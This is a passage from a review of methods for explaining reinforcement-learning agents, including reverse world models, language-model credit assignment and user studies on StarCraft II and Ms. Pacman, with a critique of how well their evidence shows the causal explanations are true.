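Singh and colleagues tested this with agents that make coffee in a small two-dimensional world. The agents trained in kitchens where nothing moved, and the researchers then moved, blocked or removed an object. The generated image shows the surroundings the agent was used to, so a user can spot the difference. In a user study, people who saw these images were better at identifying what had changed.

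The method doesn't directly look for a state in which the policy would choose the wanted action. The reverse model learns which states usually came before, and by Bayes' rule

$$P(s_t \mid s_{t+1}, a_t) \propto P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\; \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\; P(s_t).$$

The policy $\pi$ is only one of the three factors. Suppose the wanted action leads to the same next state equally often from two states. The first state makes up 90% of the records, and the agent takes the action there 5% of the time. The second makes up 10%, and the agent takes the action there 40% of the time. The products are 0.045 and 0.040, so the reverse model is slightly more likely to generate the first state, even though the agent rarely takes the action there. Singh and colleagues don't report checking what the policy does in the generated state, although they could easily have run the policy on it.

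The method can also fail in familiar surroundings, because the next state in step 2 comes from the agent's real state, which makes the real state a correct answer in step 3. If an agent with seven depots builds another and the user wanted a barracks, a good reverse model could return a state with seven depots, which wouldn't explain the agent's choice. In the kitchen test, the real state was unlike anything in training, so the reverse model replaced it with something more familiar. The method is therefore best suited to finding out why an agent fails after its surroundings have changed. It explains the choice of action but doesn't show any later effects.

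### Asking a language model for the causes

*Beyond Temporal Proximity* (Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee, 2026) comes closest to a causal chain without learning a graph from data. Unlike an ordinary world model, its *Explanatory World Model* works backwards from an outcome that has already happened. It takes a recorded episode and the outcome, and returns the earlier events that best explain the outcome, each with a weight between 0 and 1. The experiments use the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for this, and it can name only events that occurred in the episode. One request produces the links for the whole episode.

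The aim is to help agents learn from delayed rewards. With a discount factor of 0.97, a reward that arrives 100 steps after an action counts for less than 5% of its value, and actions just before the reward get most of the credit whether or not they mattered. Corcoll and colleagues therefore move the reward back to the events that the language model named, before the agent learns from the episode. If an amount $m$ has reached an event, each named cause $c$ with weight $w_c$ gets

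$$m \cdot \frac{w_c}{\sum_{c'} w_{c'}},$$

where the sum covers the causes whose weights reach a minimum. The program can then divide each share again among the causes of that cause, up to a chosen number of rounds. An event with no named causes keeps what it has. The total reward never changes.

One of their examples comes from Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game in which the player collects materials and makes tools. The agent gets a reward of 4 at the end of the episode, made up of 0.5 for wood, 1.5 for a wooden sword and 2 for stone. The weights below are invented but give a similar result to the published example.

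In the first round, the language model lists stone (0.8), the sword (0.6), wood (0.2) and sleeping (0.05) as causes of the final reward. The minimum weight is 0.1, so sleeping is excluded. The remaining weights add up to 1.6, so stone gets 4 × 0.8/1.6 = 2, the sword gets 1.5 and wood gets 0.5.

In the second round, the causes of collecting stone are the wooden pickaxe (0.9) and wood (0.3), which get 1.5 and 0.5 of its 2 points. The causes of making the sword are the table (0.5) and wood (0.5), which get 0.75 each. Collecting wood has no named cause and keeps its 0.5.

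| Event | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Collect wood | 0.50 | 1.75 |
| Place a table | 0 | 0.75 |
| Make a wooden pickaxe | 0 | 1.50 |
| Make a wooden sword | 1.50 | 0 |
| Collect stone | 2.00 | 0 |
| Total | 4.00 | 4.00 |

The second round assigns credit to the table and the pickaxe, which the agent needed but which brought no direct reward. In the published episodes, wood likewise gets the largest share of credit, about 1.6 to 1.8.

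The links are a good starting point for an explanation, since someone who asks why the agent placed a table can follow them from the table to the sword and the final reward. The redistributed rewards are much harder to interpret. Collecting stone ends up with 0 even though it earned half of the original reward, because the rule passes its whole share on to earlier events. Dividing by the sum of the weights also hides the language model's uncertainty. If the model named only one cause, with a weight of 0.15, that cause would get the entire reward, just as it would with a weight of 1. The weights can't be negative, so they don't show an action's negative effects.

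### What the learning experiments found

In Crafter, Corcoll and colleagues paid all the rewards for technology in one lump at the end and limited the episodes to 150, 300, 500 or 1,000 steps. They used one round of redistribution. For comparison, they trained agents with PPO, a standard model-free algorithm, and with LaRe, which uses a language model to design a hidden reward signal. The results, which they give mainly as curves, depended on the length of the episodes:

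- PPO stayed close to the level of random play at every length.
- At 150 steps, the Explanatory World Model was only slightly ahead of LaRe.
- It remained ahead at 300 and 500 steps, and the gap widened with the length.
- At 1,000 steps, its return was about twice that of LaRe.

In the other game, WordCraft, the agent combines items into new ones. It has up to 50 attempts per episode and gets a single reward for creating a target item. When the target took two combinations, all the methods reached the maximum return. When it took three, PPO ended up little better than random play and LaRe barely learned, while the Explanatory World Model performed almost as well as a version given the true recipes instead of the language model's answers.

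These results are good evidence that the language model's links help with long delays. The WordCraft result suggests that many of its links were right, since they worked almost as well as the true recipes. But Corcoll and colleagues compare only the returns of the two versions, not the links themselves.

### Why better learning doesn't show that the causes are true

A reward signal only has to make good behaviour more likely, and it can do that even by rewarding an event that doesn't cause the good outcome. For example, if an agent always turns north before it collects wood, rewarding the turn would lead to more wood as long as the habit lasted, even though turning north doesn't help the agent collect wood.

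Corcoll and colleagues' own experiments show that a wrong explanation can be useful. In a simulation of video recommendations, users leave when they see too many videos with the same tags. The language model inferred a rule that blocks any video sharing a tag with the last five, and the average return rose from 3.8 to 6.7. The researchers then extended the rule to all earlier videos in the session. This version blocks videos that the simulated users would have accepted, yet it raised the return to 13.2, compared with 15.7 for the true rule. (Here the program used the explanation to block actions and not to move rewards.)

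In their experiment with film recommendations, the simulation gives each film a score that depends only on the user and the film, then adds up the scores at the end, so each film's contribution to the total is known exactly. The language model received only the total and had to divide it among the films. Agents that learned from its estimates did better than agents that learned from the exact scores.

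The language model's division of the reward was more useful than the exact scores, but it was not a correct account of where that reward came from. Information about films in the language model may have corrected errors in the training scores. This is possible because the researchers evaluated the agents with a different model of the users' tastes.

Different explanations can also be useful at the same time. Corcoll and colleagues wrote six prompts based on different ideas of what makes a good explanation, such as identifying an event without which the outcome would be less expected, or giving a few simple causes. In a test on recorded video recommendations, all six improved the average accuracy of predictions about which videos users would engage with. If the prompts lead to different causes, as intended, we can't tell from an improvement which causes are the true ones.

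The explanations also depend on the language model's prior knowledge. The agents did worse when the researchers replaced the film titles with anonymous labels. In another test with mostly anonymous videos, the method did worse than giving the agent its reward at each step. The Crafter experiments used a version of the game with symbols instead of images. So this method needs events with meaningful names, even though it doesn't need a causal graph, and the language model could infer little from a list of unlabelled numbers from a world model.

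Familiar names can also lead a language model to give the wrong cause. If someone changed the rules of Crafter so that stone no longer required a pickaxe, the model might still list the pickaxe as a cause because it is one in the usual game. Checking the link would require an intervention in the game itself, whereas the prompt about removing an event only has the language model predict the result of one.

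A link that misrepresents the game can still help explain the agent if the agent learned from it, as with the missing arrow from workers to money.

### Choosing a method

The table lists the situations each method suits best. Several methods can be combined. For instance, reward decomposition can identify which kind of reward matters, and a simulated future can then show some of the steps that lead to it.

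| Situation | Method | What the user gets | What is missing from the causal chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent sees images of a simple environment, and nobody can list the variables | Sparse graph over learned features (Volodin) | A graph that can be followed through time | Names for the variables |
| A robot's world model predicts video | Chosen intermediate predictions (Xu and colleagues) | Predicted motion and positions | Links between events, and the reward |
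| People can define concepts and label examples of them | Expected consequences (van der Waa and colleagues) | Consequences that differ between two strategies | Links between the consequences |
| Chance has a large effect on the outcome | Counterfactual world model (Kim and colleagues) | What would have happened with the same luck | The route from the action to the reward |
| The reward has several meaningful parts | Reward decomposition or experiential explanations | The kinds of reward behind a choice | All the steps in between |
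| Training hasn't started, and the states are easy to describe | Intended outcomes (Yau and colleagues) | The future states behind the agent's values | Links and a reliable order |
| The agent fails after its surroundings change | Reverse world model (Singh and colleagues) | An image of the state that the agent was used to | Everything after the action |
| The recorded events have meaningful names | Explanatory World Model (Corcoll and colleagues) | Links from an outcome back to earlier events | Evidence that the links are true |

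## Testing whether people understand the agent better

An explanation can describe the agent correctly without helping the reader. Researchers test whether it helps by measuring what people can do after reading it and asking them what they think of it.

### What the usual measures can show

The most common test of understanding is *task prediction*. Participants watch the agent and predict its next action, and researchers compare each prediction with what the agent did. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, like this test because the answers are easy to verify. But the right answer may be easy to guess, and a single action reveals little about a plan that takes hundreds of steps. Researchers also can't use the test with explanations that mention the next action, because they would give the answer away.

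Another problem with delayed effects is that people can predict an agent's habits without knowing the reasons for them. Someone who notices that the agent builds a depot whenever it has 400 units of money can predict the next depot without knowing what depots are for.

Gyevnar and Towers describe several alternatives, in which participants name the agent's overall goal, its next sub-goal, or a change in the state that would make it act differently. Sub-goals such as "get a barracks" suit long tasks, but researchers have no agreed way to determine an agent's true sub-goal.

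Researchers measure satisfaction by asking participants to rate an explanation, usually from 1 to 5, on whether it was complete, detailed enough, satisfying and helpful for understanding. The ratings show whether people like an explanation, which matters if they are free to ignore it, but people can like an explanation without learning anything from it. Gyevnar and Towers add that the results may depend on how the questions are worded and who answers them.

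Trust ratings measure whether people feel confident in the agent and find it predictable, reliable or safe. More trust is an improvement only if the agent deserves it. A good explanation of a bad agent should lower trust, so a trust score is hard to interpret unless the study includes both good and bad agents.

### Action influence explanations in StarCraft II

Madumal and colleagues tested their explanations on 120 people, recruited online in the United States and divided evenly into four groups. The first group saw only video of the agent playing. The second also saw explanations that named the variables an action was likely to increase, based on a template by Khan and colleagues. The third saw causal explanations from the hand-drawn graph, and the fourth saw causal explanations from a more detailed version of it.

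Participants watched five 15-second clips and could ask "why" or "why not" about any action. Each answer came with a picture of the relevant part of the graph. They then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action. In four of these, the behaviour followed a causal chain participants had already seen, with different numbers. In the other four, they had to combine chains from different clips. A correct prediction earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1 and a wrong prediction earned 0.

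| Group | Mean score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Video only | 8.53 |
| Relevant variables | 8.97 |
| Detailed causal graph | 10.20 |
| Causal graph | 10.90 |

The four groups differed significantly overall (p = 0.003). In pairwise comparisons, the causal graph was significantly better than both video alone (p = 0.006) and relevant variables (p = 0.034), though the paper's running text swaps these two p-values. The detailed graph wasn't significantly better than video alone or relevant variables.

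The first group's score is close to the 8 points someone would get by answering "I don't know" every time, but hardly anyone chose that answer. When Madumal and colleagues gave it 0 points instead of 1, the averages barely changed. On this stricter scoring, the causal group predicted about 5.5 of 8 actions correctly and the video group about 4.2. That's a useful gain, but people with the causal explanations still got almost a third of the predictions wrong.

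The satisfaction results were more mixed than the paper's summary suggests. People rated the causal explanations as significantly more complete, sufficient and satisfying than the relevant-variables explanations. Only the rating for sufficient detail was significantly higher than with video alone (p = 0.039). The rating for understanding didn't differ significantly in either comparison, even though the causal group was better at predicting the agent.

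None of the four trust ratings (confident, predictable, reliable and safe) improved significantly, although the averages were higher with causal explanations. Madumal and colleagues suggest that trust may need more interaction, or that their agent wasn't a trustworthy player. The study could also have been too small to detect a real effect. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point, a comparison of two groups of 30 would detect a true difference of half a point only about half the time.

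### How people explain an agent themselves

For *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, the same group asked 30 people to explain a StarCraft II agent in their own words. Ten had seen only the agent's behaviour, ten had seen explanations based on states and actions, and ten had seen causal explanations. In each of eight rounds, every participant predicted the agent's next action and then wrote an explanation, for a total of 240.

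The researchers labelled the concepts in each text. The most frequent were the agent's actions and the features of its situation, followed by references to time, which the researchers interpret as references to future actions. One participant wrote that the agent would want barracks so it could then train soldiers for attacks. Causal statements also appeared in the groups that hadn't seen causal explanations.

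These results support including later actions in an explanation, but less strongly than the introduction implies by saying that people "predominantly" mentioned them. The label covered any reference to time, including words such as "right away". And participants wrote each explanation on the page where they had just predicted the agent's next action, which probably encouraged them to write about the future.

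### Do distal explanations help more?

In all six benchmark tasks, the distal model's small decision tree predicted the agent's actions better than the earlier equations did. This comparison covers only the tree, not the network that predicts the later action.

They also don't show how well a person will predict the agent's actions. The earlier equations predicted 94.7% of actions in StarCraft II, while people who read explanations based on such equations got about 68% right. The comparison is rough because the test situations differed, but readers clearly miss much of what the model captures.

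The human study had 90 participants and three scenarios built with StarCraft II:

- In the adversarial scenario, the agent builds a base and destroys the enemy's.
- In the rescue scenario, it finds a missing unit and flies it home.
- In the collaborative scenario, the agent and the participant put up a series of buildings that lead to an elite unit, which the participant then has to transport.

Each participant saw all three scenarios, one with video only, one with causal explanations and one with distal explanations. Thirty people saw each combination of scenario and explanation type and made four predictions, so each percentage below is based on 120 answers. In the collaborative scenario, participants had to say what they should do next, not what the agent would do.

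| Scenario | Video only | Causal | Distal | p-value, distal against causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 38% | 53% | 60% | 0.297 |
| Rescue | 62% | 71% | 80% | 0.095 |
| Collaborative | 46% | 50% | 81% | below 0.001 |

(The paper also gives 50% for causal explanations in the adversarial scenario, but its test statistics fit 53%.)

Distal explanations were significantly better than video alone in all three scenarios, but significantly better than causal explanations only in the collaborative one. The paper leaves open why this difference was so large. Naming a later action in the building sequence may have come close to telling participants what to do next. That would be useful in a real team, but it would make the score weaker evidence that people understood the agent.

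The study also casts some doubt on the earlier result for causal explanations. In the adversarial scenario, causal explanations beat video alone in a test comparing the proportions of correct answers (p = 0.019), but that test treats the answers as independent even though each person gave four. A t-test for the same scenario gave p = 0.056, and neither test found a significant benefit in the other two scenarios. The averages all favoured causal explanations, so the benefit may be real but smaller or less reliable than the first study suggested.

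Satisfaction followed a similar pattern. In the collaborative scenario, about 40% of participants gave distal explanations the top rating on each of four questions, compared with about 20% for causal ones. In the adversarial scenario, distal explanations were rated significantly better only for sufficient detail (56% against 40%), and the rescue scenario showed no significant differences.

### Finding out why an agent fails

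Singh and colleagues asked people to find the cause of a failure rather than predict an action. Their 70 participants watched the coffee-making agents fail in four altered kitchens. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots. Beside each snapshot, the 37 people in the explanation group also saw the reverse world model's image of the surroundings the agent had expected. Participants chose one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

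| Change to the kitchen | With expected images | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Non-essential object removed | 27.0% | 3.0% |
| Essential object moved | 86.5% | 33.3% |
| Essential object blocked | 62.2% | 27.3% |
| Essential object removed | 83.8% | 42.4% |
| All four | 64.9% | 26.5% |

All these differences were significant. The explanation group was also more satisfied, reported more trust and found the task less demanding. It took about as long as the other group (3.55 minutes per kitchen against 3.68).

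This is a strong result, but participants could find the answer by comparing two pictures, without needing to know how an action leads to a later reward. The increase in trust is also hard to interpret, since participants had watched the agent fail every time. One of the statements they rated was about being wary of "the tool", so they may have been rating the error reports and not the agent.

### Looking ahead helps, but people misjudge what they know

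Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, tested whether people can tell what an agent is trying to achieve. They trained agents with four different goals in the video game Ms. Pacman: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as fast as possible. Each of 100 participants saw four kinds of explanation and answered four questions about each. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

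| Explanation | Correct goals |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent's play from a similar situation in training | 53.0% |
| Summary of expected rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |

The two explanations that described the future did best. But the most successful one was also the only video, so people may have been helped by watching the agent play rather than by information about the future. The reward summary was useful mainly for the agent whose goal was to lose a life, which people identified 50.5% of the time. That agent was the only one with negative rewards, so people could recognize it by the sign of the numbers. For the other three goals, people who saw the summary did little better than guessing.

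People's ratings of how well they understood an explanation didn't correlate with how many goals they identified. People shown descriptions of the next action were less accurate when they felt more confident. Among people shown saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. Ratings of satisfaction or understanding therefore can't replace a test with right and wrong answers.

### From hand-drawn graphs to learned ones

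Yu and colleagues report no user study and support their chains with examples and computer experiments. Both studies by Madumal's group used graphs drawn by people, so the evidence that causal chains help people comes from chains whose arrows an expert chose.

In a small study of CausalXRL, Zhang and colleagues showed people a causal graph learned from data. Eight experienced strategy-game players answered multiple-choice questions about MicroRTS, such as which units the agent would build to counter an enemy about to produce heavy units. With the graph for the current state, all 8 answers were correct. Without it, 4 of 8 were correct, although in that condition the players could look at earlier states and feature-importance scores. If we treat the answers as independent, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.08. Zhang and colleagues call the results exploratory.

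The players also rated the graphs for individual states at 4 or more out of 5 on average for understanding and trust. However, the arrows in these graphs aren't tied to the agent's actions, and nobody followed them through time to a reward. We can therefore learn little from the study about the chains that Yu and colleagues generate.

Some of the benefit may carry over, because if a program finds the same arrows an expert would draw, the same template gives the reader the same sentence. But chains that run through time are longer than those in Madumal and colleagues' graph, and their more detailed graph didn't improve predictions. The arrows can also be wrong, and the usual tests may not reveal it.

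The false arrow from game time to supply depots, which appeared when Yu and colleagues relied on attention alone, could improve a person's score for task prediction. A reader would conclude from it that the number of depots grows as the game goes on, which would help them predict the agent because it kept building depots. The mistake would show only if someone asked what would happen to the number of depots if the agent stopped building them.

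The missing arrow from workers to money could also go unnoticed because people who know StarCraft would fill in the income themselves and answer correctly despite the gap in the chain. A newcomer would have no reason to think that workers bring in money. An expert's graph has an advantage here because the person who drew it shares the reader's common sense.

### Would people like a wrong chain just as much?

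None of these studies gave people a deliberately false chain, but several results suggest that a fluent false chain could also raise satisfaction. Towers and colleagues found that people couldn't judge their own understanding. Zhang, Guo and colleagues found that laypeople struggled to spot invented facts in explanations written by language models.

One of Zhang and colleagues' eight players was puzzled by the two negative arrows between heavy and ranged units, but accepted them as clear and valid after the experimenter explained the trade-off in production. Yet when Zhang and colleagues raised the evidence required for an arrow from 95% to 99% in a graph of the whole game, these two arrows were among the three that disappeared. A plausible story was enough to make a player accept arrows with relatively weak support, although the arrows may still be correct.

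Readers would probably notice some errors. For example, most people would doubt that supply depots multiply by themselves, especially if they can see the agent building them. A wrong chain is likely to do the most harm in an unfamiliar task, where people most need the explanation and are least able to check it.

### A study that could settle the question

A suitable experiment could keep the rules of Build-Marine but rename depots "wells", barracks "mills" and marines "lanterns", for example, so that nobody could rely on knowledge of StarCraft. The agent should learn in the real game rather than in a learned model of it. Otherwise, a missing arrow might correctly describe what the agent had learned, and it would be unclear whether to count it as an error.

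All participants would watch the same clips. The researchers would assign them at random to one of five groups:

| Group | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Video only | None |
| Verified chain | A chain from an expert's graph, with every arrow confirmed by intervention |
| False arrow | The verified chain, but with game time as the cause of wells |
| Missing arrow | The verified chain without the arrow from workers to money |
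| Learned chain | A chain from a discovered graph, with whatever errors it contains |

Every group that gets an explanation should see sentences of the same style and about the same length. Otherwise people might prefer one explanation simply because it is easier to read.

The main outcome would be the share of questions about interventions that participants answer correctly. For example, would the number of wells keep rising if the agent stopped building them? Would money come in faster if the agent had ten more workers? If the agent had done nothing instead of building a well, would it have more or fewer lanterns twenty steps later? The researchers could find the right answers by rerunning the game with each change. Only some of the questions should depend on the altered arrows, so that the researchers can separate the effect of the error from a general difference between the groups.

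Participants would also predict the agent's next action, rate their satisfaction and trust, and mark any link they doubted. If the false arrow led to more wrong answers about wells but the ratings stayed as high as for the verified chain, high ratings wouldn't show that an explanation is true. If task prediction stayed the same too, researchers couldn't use Madumal and colleagues' measures to tell a true chain from a false one. Comparing the learned and verified chains would show how far the results for hand-drawn graphs apply to learned chains.

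The study would need more people than most of the studies above. If individual scores on the intervention questions have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, 44 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point drop. Showing that two groups are about equally satisfied is harder, because a non-significant difference isn't evidence of equality. If satisfaction ratings on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of 1 point, ruling out a difference of more than 0.3 points would take about 190 people per group.
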